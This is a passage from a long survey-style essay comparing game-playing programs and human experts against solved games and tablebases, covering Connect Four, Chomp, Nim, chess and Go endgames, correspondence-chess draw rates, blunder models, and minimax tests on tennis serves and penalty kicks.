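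A year later, the no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling found worse than always folding were at least 750 times as exploitable as the earlier program. Their designers had also used methods based on equilibrium theory, but only on simplified versions of the game, with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together. An equilibrium of a simplified game can be far from any equilibrium of the full game.

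In 2017 two newer programs, Libratus and DeepStack, beat professional players at no-limit hold'em by recalculating their strategy during play. DeepStack's developers reported that local best response lost money against it. This is a clear improvement on the earlier programs, but it doesn't set an upper bound on DeepStack's exploitability. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes DeepStack, Libratus and two later programs as having learned strategies of low exploitability, but gives no measurement for the full game.

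Fan and Farina report that VRPO beat Slumbot by 0.033 big blinds a hand over a million hands, but the stated uncertainty of 0.019 is more than half that margin. The strategy that played the match also differed somewhat from the one that training produced. Fan and Farina combined the networks from the last several thousand rounds of training, then made the result favour its preferred actions more strongly, because regularisation had left it with some bad plays, such as occasionally betting everything at the start of a hand. Even if the training method had a convergence theorem, the theorem would not have applied directly to the program that played Slumbot.

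Stratego is a board game in which each player's pieces are hidden from the other. DeepNash, the program that used R-NaD, reached the level of human experts in 2022. In 2025 Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues presented Ataraxos, which combines self-play reinforcement learning with search during the game. Fan and Farina describe it as vastly superhuman. The evidence for both programs comes from matches, because Stratego is too large to compute exact exploitability. An opponent trained specifically to beat Ataraxos might still succeed, as one did against the Go agent that Timbers and colleagues trained.

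## Learned players tested against solved games

In AlphaZero's Go match with AlphaGo Zero, wins by both colours showed that the players made mistakes. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues from Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta, points out that both colours also win when programs of AlphaZero's type play themselves, so a program's games against itself can prove that it isn't perfect. Drawing all of those games wouldn't prove that the program is perfect, because it might be missing the same wins for both colours.

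It also doesn't show how common the mistakes are, and guesses about that have been wrong before. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that two top programs for the board game awari were thought to play almost perfectly until Romein and Bal solved the game. The solution showed that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. To get such figures for learned players, researchers need games, or parts of games, in which an oracle can mark every move.

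### Connect Four and Chomp

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high and try to get four in a row. The first player can force a win. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangle, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top left square loses. The first player can win from any rectangle of more than one square, but nobody knows a general rule for doing so.

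In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small versions of AlphaZero on both games. Each round of training consisted of 700 games of self-play and an update of the network. They ran 20 rounds for Connect Four (14,000 games) and 10 for Chomp (7,000 games), whereas the well-known programs learn from millions of games. They trained each version three times, had the trained programs play 60 games against themselves, and used an exact solver to grade the programs' moves in those games and in a few dozen random positions.

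| Training | Measure | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | Moves that match the oracle | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Self-play alone | Games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Self-play alone | Random positions correct | 33 of 56 | 17 of 34 | 14 of 35 |
| With oracle labels | Moves that match the oracle | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| With oracle labels | Games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
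| With oracle labels | Random positions correct | 43 of 56 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four figures depend on a strict rule. The solver scores a fast win above a slow one and a slow loss above a fast one, and only moves with the top score count as correct. A slower win therefore counts as a mistake, even though it doesn't change the result under perfect play. Kong and colleagues print one complete game by the program that trained on self-play alone, in which 8 of the 39 moves count as mistakes. Only five of them changed the result, while one was a slower win and two made a loss faster. If only changes of result counted, the program's score for this game would rise from 79% to 87%.

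However, 13 of the 39 moves came in lost positions, where no move can lose value. Of the other 26 moves, 21 (81%) kept the result. In this game, the strict rule and the lost positions almost cancel out. We can't tell from one game whether this is true of all 60, and some of them might contain slow wins but no value-losing mistake.

Chomp is simpler to score because it has no draws. The solver labels only won positions, and any winning move counts as correct, so every wrong move turns a win into a loss.

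The program did much better on square Chomp boards. The first player can easily win on these by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. In the games that Kong and colleagues print for 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the program does this and never misses a win. In the printed game on the 10 × 11 board, each of the first three moves was a mistake. Only 32 of the 110 squares were left after those moves, and the program found the winning move in all ten of the later positions that could be won.

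The lower half of the table comes from programs that Kong and colleagues trained with an extra loss term, which rewards the network for giving high probability to the oracle's best moves. Self-play and search stayed the same. On the 10 × 11 board, these programs played 60 games without a mistake, so the network was large enough to learn the moves needed in those games. The result doesn't show that self-play could never have found those moves, since 7,000 games is very few. Kong and colleagues call a weak training signal only a plausible explanation. They describe their programs as strong but report no matches against other players, so the tests measure distance from perfect play, not strength.

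### Nim and the parity problem

Chomp is an *impartial* game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that AlphaZero's way of learning is badly suited to such games. Their main example is Nim, which a person can play perfectly with pencil and paper. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

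To find the right move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the 1s in each column. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, there is one 1 in the eights column, two in the fours, two in the twos and five in the ones.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones in the column | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 2 (even) | 5 (odd) |

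Writing 1 for an odd column and 0 for an even one gives 1001, the *exclusive-or* of the heap sizes, also called the nim-sum. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise she can win. Her only winning move here is to take the whole heap of nine, which makes every column even. Her opponent must then change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and she can always make them all even again. The empty board has only even columns, so she takes the last counter.

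A count's *parity* is whether it is odd or even, and knowing only part of the count doesn't help in guessing its parity. Suppose someone hid the heap of nine, and it was equally likely to have any size from 0 to 15. The chance that the position is lost would be one in 16 whatever the sizes of the other four heaps, so seeing them wouldn't help. But in chess, someone who can see most of the board can usually make a fair guess about who is winning.

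Small errors also greatly reduce accuracy. If a network has an independent 5% chance of misreading each of 10 binary digits, it gets their parity right 67% of the time. With 50 digits, it is right 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

Self-play makes the problem worse. Early in training both sides play badly, so many won positions end in losses and enter the training data with the wrong label. Wrong labels occur in other games too. In the Connect Four games that Kong and colleagues marked, the program trained on self-play alone won from 117 of 814 lost positions. But Zhou and Riis cite earlier work in which a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network's parity predictions to guesswork. Such a network can't guide the search, so self-play doesn't produce better games to learn from.

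In Zhou and Riis's experiments, programs of this kind became proficient only with fewer than 10 heaps, although one might have expected them to cope with 50 or more. Changing the training settings made little difference. On large boards, the network's move probabilities and value estimates were often no better than random. The programs did better near the end of a game because the search can go through all the remaining possibilities.

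Zhou and Riis distinguish between a "champion", which wins its games, and an "expert", which has mastered the game's legal positions in general. The Chomp program trained with oracle labels on the 10 × 11 board is a champion but not an expert. The first player made no mistakes in any of the 60 games, so the second player never had a winning position. In random positions, the program missed the win 6 times in 35.

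Riis suggested giving the network several recent positions as input, which makes changes to Nim heaps easier to detect. Kong and colleagues tried this on Chomp, but it didn't help. The programs matched the oracle on 48.3% of moves on the 9 × 10 board and 46.3% on the 10 × 11 board.

### Chess endgames

Researchers can use tablebases to test strong chess programs directly, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) did with human moves. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested Leela Chess Zero on all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, kings included. They used every position in which the choice of move could change the result and counted a move as a mistake only if it did, so their figures are error rates on critical moves.

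The study compared an early network, rated 1717, with a strong one, rated 3062. Each played both with a 400-visit search and without search, choosing moves directly from the network's probabilities. The combined error rates on the 20.6 million four-piece positions were as follows:

| Network | No search | 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.003% |

Search removed 92% of the early network's mistakes and 98.5% of the strong network's, so a better network also made the search more effective. With three pieces, the strong network made no mistakes when it used a 400-visit search.

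Much of this accuracy comes from the search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) similarly reports that, in a game that is a draw under perfect play, AlphaZero with search achieved optimal results against an oracle but did considerably worse with its network alone. A match against an oracle can't test whether the program would win after an opponent's blunder, because an oracle never blunders.

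Haque (2021) extended the chess test to one five-piece endgame, in which a king, queen and rook play against a king and queen. This endgame has too many positions to test them all, so she tested a random sample of 1%.

| Search | Error rate, four pieces | Error rate, five pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 visits | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 visits | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 visits | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

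Increasing search from 400 to 1,600 visits cut the error rate by a factor of about eight with four pieces but only about three with five. At 1,600 visits, the program was wrong roughly 70 times as often in the five-piece endgame as with four pieces. Haque chose the five-piece endgame partly because it contains difficult positions, so the extra piece may not account for the whole increase. Nobody can run the same test on middlegames, which have many more pieces.

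Stockfish has a different kind of network, which its developers trained to predict the results of its older evaluation function. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) compared the two programs without search on endgames with three to five pieces. Stockfish misplayed 1.5% of won positions and 1.7% of drawn ones, while Leela misplayed 1.3% and 1.1%, respectively. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because they include positions in which every move is safe.

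Some of the mistakes would surprise a human player. When Stockfish had a queen and rook against a single pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with only 57.5% of those it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues retested four groups of positions with 400 nodes of search, and both programs made far fewer mistakes in them.

### Go endgames

A Go board fills up during the game, so there are no endgame tablebases for it. But late in a game, the areas still in dispute may be completely separate. A solver can then analyse each area by itself and combine the results exactly, using the branch of mathematics that covers Nim.

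Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They began with 22 published problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point under perfect play. With its strong network and no search, KataGo found a correct move in 58% of them, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 74%. In 126 positions from games the solver had played perfectly, it scored 94% without search and 98% with it. These positions are easier, partly because many have several winning moves.

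KataGo then played White against the solver from 120 such positions, all won for White. It won 109 games and lost 11. The talk gives the search limit for this match as 100 visits, and the published paper gives 500. The 9% loss rate is about what we would expect from the error rate on single moves, since a player who is right 98.3% of the time gets through six critical moves without a mistake in 90% of games.

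More search did not reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits, and the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one of the original problems, the only winning move is K1. The network gives K1 a probability of about 10% and a losing move 35%. After 200,000 visits, KataGo had still not found K1 and put White's chance of winning at about a third, when the true figure is 100%. In another problem, it found a winning move at about 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one.

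The chess and Go results probably differ because searching ahead soon reaches easier positions in small chess endgames but not in the Go problems. In the chess endgames, one side soon has a new queen or has lost a piece, and the network evaluates these positions correctly. In the Go problems, the solution can be more than 60 moves long, and the result depends on half a point in the total across all the areas. The positions a few moves later are about as hard to evaluate as the first, so a deeper search mostly adds more unreliable estimates. Husna and Müller also found that the network had not learned the exact relative values of similar moves and often favoured a simple capture over a move worth slightly more.

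### Which positions learned players get right

Learned players come closest to perfect play when a wrong move has quick consequences, when local patterns indicate the right move, and when similar positions were common in training. The evidence is strongest for the first condition.

Haque and colleagues measured how quickly consequences appear, using a quantity they call *decision depth*. It is the number of single moves to checkmate, counted under best play in a won position and after the losing move that holds out longest in a drawn one. In queen-against-rook endgames, the network without search made some mistakes even at low depths, but a 400-visit search corrected all of these and left errors only at high depths.

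Haque and colleagues say in their talk that even a small search removes all errors below a depth of 35. That can't be true of every endgame, because Haque's thesis describes a position of depth 23 that a 400-visit search gets wrong, and one of depth 33 that searches of up to 1,600 visits get wrong.

The position of depth 33 shows why depth matters. Each side has a king and one pawn, and White wins by advancing the pawn two squares. The network scores the positions just after this move as close to a draw, and scores positions as a certain win only about 15 single moves later, when both sides have promoted their pawns and White can capture Black's new queen. At 2,200 visits the search began to reach those later positions, and White's estimated chances jumped. From 2,700 visits the program chose the right move.

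A long win isn't always hard to start. The longest win in the five-piece endgame takes 131 single moves, but the bare network chose a winning move immediately. In another position from the same endgame, with a depth of only 43, the search's top choice was a winning move for the first 36 visits, then drawing moves until visit 80,187. Haque identifies this as a local case of game-tree pathology.

A refutation is also easy to miss if it begins with an unlikely-looking move. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, gave Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed problem with a forced checkmate in 15 moves. Leela's network gave the first move of the solution a probability of 7.4%. Its search examined 60 million positions, only 0.36% of them following that move, and never found the checkmate. Stockfish found it, but only at a reported search depth of about 40 single moves.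 Composers make such problems hard on purpose, so this example is weak evidence of how often Leela would miss a win in an ordinary game.

The importance of local patterns is harder to establish, because the large Nim boards and the Go problems also require long calculations. Chomp allows a better comparison because 9 × 9 and 9 × 10 boards are almost the same size, but only the 9 × 9 board has a simple winning rule, in which each reply depends on the opponent's last move. The program followed that rule without a mistake in the printed 9 × 9 game, but it missed 39% of its winning chances on the 9 × 10 board.

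Haque and colleagues found that Leela's bare network made more mistakes in positions with rare decision depths, even when the depth was low. The relationship disappeared when Leela used search. However, they measured rarity by counting positions in the tablebase, and left for later work how often Leela met such positions in its training games. The Connect Four program also did worse in unfamiliar positions, matching the oracle 59% of the time in random positions and 78.5% in its own games. Unfamiliarity may explain the gap, but the test used only 56 random positions, and the closing moves of a full game are often forced, which makes them easy to get right.

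## Human experts in chess, checkers and Othello

Most of the evidence about human experts comes from games those experts have already played, whereas researchers can run a program through millions of positions. The simplest test is to check whether top players' results match the proved value of the game.

In checkers, expert results match well with the proof that perfect play ends in a draw. When Marion Tinsley and Chinook played a match in 1992, fifteen years before the proof, 33 of the 39 games were draws. Tinsley won four and Chinook two. Their 1994 rematch began with six draws before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. The comparison is a little loose, because tournament players start from randomly chosen openings and the proof leaves open whether some of these lose for Black. The proof probably changed little about how people play, since nobody can memorise a strategy that fills a database.

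In Othello, a draw is much harder to reach. The players must finish with equal numbers of discs, usually 32 each, so a mistake that costs a single disc turns a draw into a loss. If two experts played so well that the final margin never exceeded ten discs, and every even margin from −10 to +10 were equally likely, they would draw only one game in eleven. A low draw rate would be consistent with experts playing almost perfectly and with Othello being a draw under perfect play. Takizawa says this result was no surprise because Othello experts had already predicted it.

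### Draws in correspondence chess

Nobody has solved chess, so people infer the value of the starting position from the results of strong games. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that all experts accepted that a game should end in a draw with proper play on both sides. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) contrasts this with his 1886 title match, in which 75% of the 20 games were decisive. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games were decisive. The starting position had the same value in both periods, so the difference must come from the players.

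The best human games for this argument come from correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to consult engines. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals. The figures for the 33rd come from the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

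| Final | Years | Games on record | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74% |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 136 | 123 | 90% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

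More thinking time doesn't explain the recent rise in draws. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* both give a limit of ten moves in 50 days, yet the share of draws rose by 16 percentage points between the two events.

Even the remaining decisive games were mostly not decided by the quality of play. All ten wins in the 33rd final came about because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The other 16 finalists drew all 120 games among themselves. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and The Spectator reports that he seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. According to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC Statistics*, the other players' games among themselves produced 116 draws and four decisive results. One of the four came from a clerical error in entering a move, and The Spectator counts only one as an ordinary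 win. When Tani (2026) described the progress of the 34th final in the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 54% of the games had finished, and all of them were draws.

### Shared blind spots

The forum post on the 32nd final describes the 116 draws as games with no errors and the four decisive games as games with one error each. That count assumes that the starting position is a draw, which has not been proven. Even if it is, a drawn game may contain two mistakes that cancel out. If chess is instead a forced win for White, White made a value-losing mistake in every drawn game.

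Suppose White has a forced win and finds it with a probability of 5% in each game, independently of the other games. The chance of 120 draws in a row would then be 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. With a probability of 2.5%, it would be about 5%. So if the games were independent, the 33rd final would be good evidence that White finds a win in less than about one game in 40.

But the games are not independent. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, joked that so many draws were no surprise with 17 versions of Stockfish playing. Another poster in the forum thread believed that every finalist checks planned moves with Stockfish, even if some choose other moves that it rates as equally safe. If all the players trust engines that overlook the same win, they will draw 120 games as easily as one, and another thousand would add almost no evidence.

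Engines have had such blind spots. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes one from an earlier game and gives the moves. The engines of the time recommended that White castle because this kept an extra pawn, although Black could then block the position and draw easily. Edwards moved a rook instead and won the endgame. When he later checked his old games with newer engines, he found serious errors in almost every game. A record of games between players who relied on the older engines would not have revealed those errors.

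Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, argues that engines still plan badly over long stretches when the pawns are fixed. He tried to exploit this in one game of the 32nd final and spent 37 moves provoking a single pawn advance. He believed he could force the next one too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. The only evidence that the plan would have worked is his own claim, but engines could miss this sort of plan.

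Some seven-piece chess endgames are known to take more than 500 moves to win, ignoring the 50-move rule. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Kenneth Regan notes that no program of the time would find many of the moves without a tablebase. Two programs without one would probably draw every time they played such a position against each other.

In Othello, a proof has tested an engine's estimates of position values. Takizawa had Edax estimate the values of positions ten moves into the game, then selected 2,587 positions whose predicted values, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. All of these predictions were correct. However, some positions that Edax rated as one-sided took very long to solve. Takizawa suspects systematic errors in its evaluation, especially in positions that seldom occur in real games. Shared errors would be hardest to notice in such positions.

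Chess is probably a draw. The correspondence results make it very unlikely that White has a win that today's engines can find in a few days, and the Othello proof suggests that strong engines can judge a starting position correctly. The correspondence results are much weaker evidence against a win that depends on hundreds of precise moves.

### Human moves against tablebases

Game results also give little information about how often or where players err. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan used tablebases to grade individual moves. They took every position with at most six pieces, including kings, from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server and a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the outcome under perfect play, and they excluded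 positions that were already lost. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. Among the amateur games, they focused on the large number played with three minutes a side.

They then asked how well the players' ratings, the time left on the clock, and the difficulty of the position predict a mistake. Their main measure of difficulty is *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are mistakes. If 12 of 20 legal moves are mistakes, the blunder potential is 0.6, and someone who moves at random errs 60% of the time.

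People do much better than that, but their error rates follow the blunder potential closely. A simple rule fits the data fairly well. It assumes that a player is *k* times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given mistake, so at blunder potential β the chance of a mistake is

β / (k − (k − 1)β).

The best fit for *k* is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these error rates.

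| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

For the amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raises the error rate more than 600 extra rating points lower it. Players rated 2700 erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3, even though the weaker group had only three minutes for the whole game. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so they aren't strictly comparable.

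The amateurs' error rate is nearly flat until they have about ten seconds left on the clock, then rises steeply. Players who spent longer on a move made more mistakes, even in the same position with the same time left. Presumably they thought for longer because they didn't know what to do.

Anderson and colleagues compared the three kinds of information by training decision trees to tell mistakes from safe moves in a set of 600,000 amateur decisions. The set was balanced so that half were mistakes and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

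| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

The fuller set of difficulty measures also covers the position one move ahead. When a position has only one safe move, people are more likely to make a mistake if the opponent would struggle to punish it, probably because such mistakes are harder to recognise. The relationship reverses when a position has only one bad move, and Anderson and colleagues couldn't explain why.

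In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions, with the ratings and clock times, and had to pick the one in which White had erred. They were right 69% of the time, while the model scored 79% on such pairs. The model used almost no information about chess beyond the counts of safe and losing moves, which came from a perfect player. The theory of perfect play therefore helps to predict where imperfect players go wrong.

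Even weak players get most of these moves right, so you can tell little from a player's rating about whether they will get any one move right. But small differences in skill add up over a game, and a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200.

The ranking also depends on how much each factor varies in the sample. Difficulty can't predict mistakes if every decision is equally difficult. The study includes such a test, using 25 positions that each produced more than 500 mistakes. The player's rating alone gave 62% correct predictions, compared with 54% for clock times. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones. These were forced wins in which the player could do no worse than draw, so a deliberate gamble can't explain the errors.

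### Regan's model of how people choose moves

Tablebases cover only the end of the game, and marking by value treats all mistakes alike. Regan's model covers earlier positions as well and takes the size of a mistake into account. An engine first evaluates every legal move. The *cost* δ of a move is how far its evaluation falls below that of the engine's best move, in units of a pawn, with an adjustment that makes differences count for less when one side is far ahead. In the version that Regan and Guy Haworth published in 2011, the probability pᵢ of choosing move *i* follows from the probability p₀ of choosing the best move:

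log(1/pᵢ) = log(1/p₀) × exp((δᵢ/s)^c).

The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₀. The number *s* describes how sensitive a player is to small differences, and a smaller *s* means she notices smaller ones. The number *c* describes how consistently she avoids large mistakes.

For example, suppose a position has three moves: the engine's favourite and two others that are 0.1 and 0.4 pawns worse. With *s* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.5, the player chooses them with probabilities of 65%, 31% and 4%. A weaker player with *s* at 0.2 and the same *c* chooses them 57%, 32% and 10% of the time, so the weaker player makes the worst move more than twice as often. As *s* approaches zero, the probability of choosing the engine's favourite approaches 100%.

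Regan fits the two numbers to large collections of games by players of known rating. He can then test whether a suspected cheat's moves agree with an engine more often than her rating predicts. He can also fit the numbers to one person's games and convert them into a rating, but with nine or ten games that rating is typically uncertain by 200 points or more either way. Average error falls almost linearly as rating rises, and Regan extends the line to zero error as part of his estimate of the rating ceiling.

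The model belongs to the same family as *quantal response*, a theory in economics in which people choose better options more often but not always. Anderson and colleagues also relate their simpler rule to that theory. Regan uses an engine rather than an oracle to measure how much worse each move is than the best one, so the engine's errors carry over into the model. The model also gives equal probabilities to moves with equal evaluations, but Regan reports that when several moves tie for best, which one the engine lists first is still significant.

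### Disagreement with a stronger player

Anderson and colleagues decided against using engines to grade moves, partly because an engine may rank one move above another even when both lead to the same result. People who compare experts with programs sometimes mistake such differences for errors. AlphaGo Zero, for example, is much stronger than human Go professionals and chooses a different move from them about half the time, but this does not mean that they err on half their moves.

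If a professional and a program differ on 50% of moves and the program errs on 2%, the professional errs on at most 52%, because she is right whenever she agrees with a correct move. If every position had only one move that keeps its value, she would also err on at least 48%, because she and the program could never both be right when they differ. But this lower limit doesn't hold if several moves keep the value. For example, two perfect players who each choose at random between two equally good moves differ half the time.

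In *Truth From Zero?*, Regan's figures from ten games between AlphaZero and Stockfish show how much agreement and accuracy can differ. He used two engines, each on a single core, to judge the moves of AlphaZero and its opponent, the 64-core Stockfish.

| Judge | Player | Agreement with judge's first choice | Average error per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | AlphaZero | 59.5% | 0.019 |
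| Komodo | Stockfish, 64 cores | 68.5% | 0.027 |
| Stockfish, one core | AlphaZero | 57.2% | 0.023 |
| Stockfish, one core | Stockfish, 64 cores | 72.1% | 0.024 |

Both judges disagreed with AlphaZero on more than 40% of its moves but rated those moves almost as good as their own choices. They agreed more often with Stockfish but gave it a higher average error. Stockfish disagreed with itself on 28% of moves when it ran on more cores. AlphaZero's developers picked these ten games from its wins, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is, and Regan considers ten games too few for firm conclusions. The games do show that a player can disagree with the judges often and still have a very small average error.

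A separate calculation makes the claim about Go professionals look implausible. Under rules without draws, one side is always winning, and a player in a lost position can't make a value-losing mistake. Suppose players throw away a won position with probability *q* each time they have one. After a correct move, the opponent must move from a lost position, and the first player then has a won position again. After a mistake, the opponent has the won position. Each won position therefore accounts for 2 − *q* moves on average, and the share of all moves that are mistakes is

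q / (2 − q).

This equals one half only if *q* is two thirds. Professionals would then have to throw away two of every three won positions they face, including those where they are far ahead and most sensible moves still win.

The claim would be more plausible if the aim were to win by as many points as possible, because a move that gives up one point would then be a mistake. But AlphaGo Zero would be unreliable for identifying such mistakes. Its training rewards only winning, so when it is ahead, its training doesn't favor a move that wins by ten points over one that wins by half a point.

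## Games that call for random choice: athletes, laboratory subjects and language models

Tennis, unlike chess, checkers and Othello, requires players to be unpredictable, because a receiver who knows where the next serve is going will return it much better. In such games, minimax predicts how often a player will choose each option, which researchers can check only over many rounds. They usually test whether every option a player uses succeeds equally often and whether each choice is independent of the earlier ones, as the theory predicts.

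### Why the options should succeed equally often

*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) treats each point of a tennis match as a small zero-sum game. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver guesses a side at the same moment. In the paper's made-up example, the server's chances of winning the point are as follows.

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
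|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

Suppose the receiver guesses left with probability θ. A serve to the left then wins with probability 0.58θ + 0.79(1 − θ), and a serve to the right with probability 0.73θ + 0.49(1 − θ). Both equal 65% when θ is two thirds. If he guessed left more often, the server could win more than 65% of points by always serving right, and if he guessed left less often, by always serving left. His minimax strategy is therefore to guess left two thirds of the time. By the same reasoning, hers is to serve left 8/15 of the time.

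So the server's win rates test the receiver's choices rather than her own, because against a receiver who guesses left two thirds of the time, she wins 65% of points wherever she aims. The order of her serves does test her own play, since a receiver can exploit any pattern in it. In other work, Walker and Wooders proved that players in equilibrium in games like tennis treat each point as if it were the only one, so the server should also ignore the score.

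Observers of a real match can count how often the server wins on each side, but they can't see the receiver's guesses or the four percentages, so they can't calculate how often she should aim left.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Walker and Wooders watched recordings of ten matches between top male players, including eight tournament finals, and noted the direction of 3,026 first serves. The chance of winning a point depends on who is serving and from which half of the court, so each match contains four separate "point games", or 40 in all. At the usual 5% significance level, two of the 40 should show significantly unequal win rates by chance. They found one, in which Pete Sampras won 61% of points when he served to Andre Agassi's left and 85% when he served to his right.

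However, the players switched sides too often for their serves to be independent, as people generally do when they try to be random. If all the serves had been independent, a result this extreme would have had a probability of about 0.1%.

For comparison, Walker and Wooders applied the same tests to a 1987 laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill. Fifty people were put in fixed pairs, and each pair played a card game 105 times. Each player chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player won if both chose jokers or if they chose different number cards, and otherwise the second player won. Both players' minimax strategy is to choose the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time.

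Penalty kicks in football are simpler than tennis points because they end almost at once. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to commit as the kicker strikes it. For *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 kicks and tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. The table gives the number of players or point games that failed each test at the 5% level, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

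| | Tennis, 40 point games | Penalties, 42 players | O'Neill's game, 50 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal success rates | 1 (2) | 3 (2.1) | 10 (2.5) |
| Choices not independent | 5 (2) | 2 (2.1) | 15 (2.5) |

Both players' choices are visible in a penalty, so Palacios-Huerta could also calculate the equilibrium frequencies from how often each combination of choices produced a goal. A kicker's "natural" side is the goalkeeper's right if the kicker is right-footed and the goalkeeper's left if he is left-footed. In equilibrium, kickers would choose their natural side 61.5% of the time, and they actually chose it 60.0% of the time. Goalkeepers would choose that side 58.0% of the time and actually chose it 57.7% of the time.

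These averages are very close to the theory, but they pool many players. If half the kickers chose their natural side 50% of the time and the other half 70%, the average would still be 60%. A kicker also faces a different goalkeeper almost every time, and the right frequencies depend on both players.

Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, looked for predictions that still hold under this kind of pooling. They had 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues, and most kickers had taken only a few. One such prediction is that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, and the data supported this. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, five had unequal success rates at the 10% level, compared with 2.7 expected by chance.

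Palacios-Huerta's figures show the same preference. Kickers aimed at the centre 7.5% of the time, and goalkeepers stayed there 1.7% of the time. He counts the centre as part of the natural side because players told him the two are equally easy to hit. His table implies that about 87% of the kicks to the centre scored, compared with about 80% of the others. There were only about 106 kicks to the centre, so the difference could be chance, but kickers may have used the centre too little.

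### How large a deviation the early tests could detect

A failure to find unequal success rates means little if the sample is too small to reveal them. One kicker in Palacios-Huerta's sample scored on 93% of his kicks to one side and 69% to the other, but his 40 kicks were not enough to reject equality at the 5% level. In Walker and Wooders's data, a point game contains about 75 serves. If the server splits them evenly between the two directions and wins about 65% of points, the two win rates must differ by more than 20 percentage points for a standard test to reject equality.

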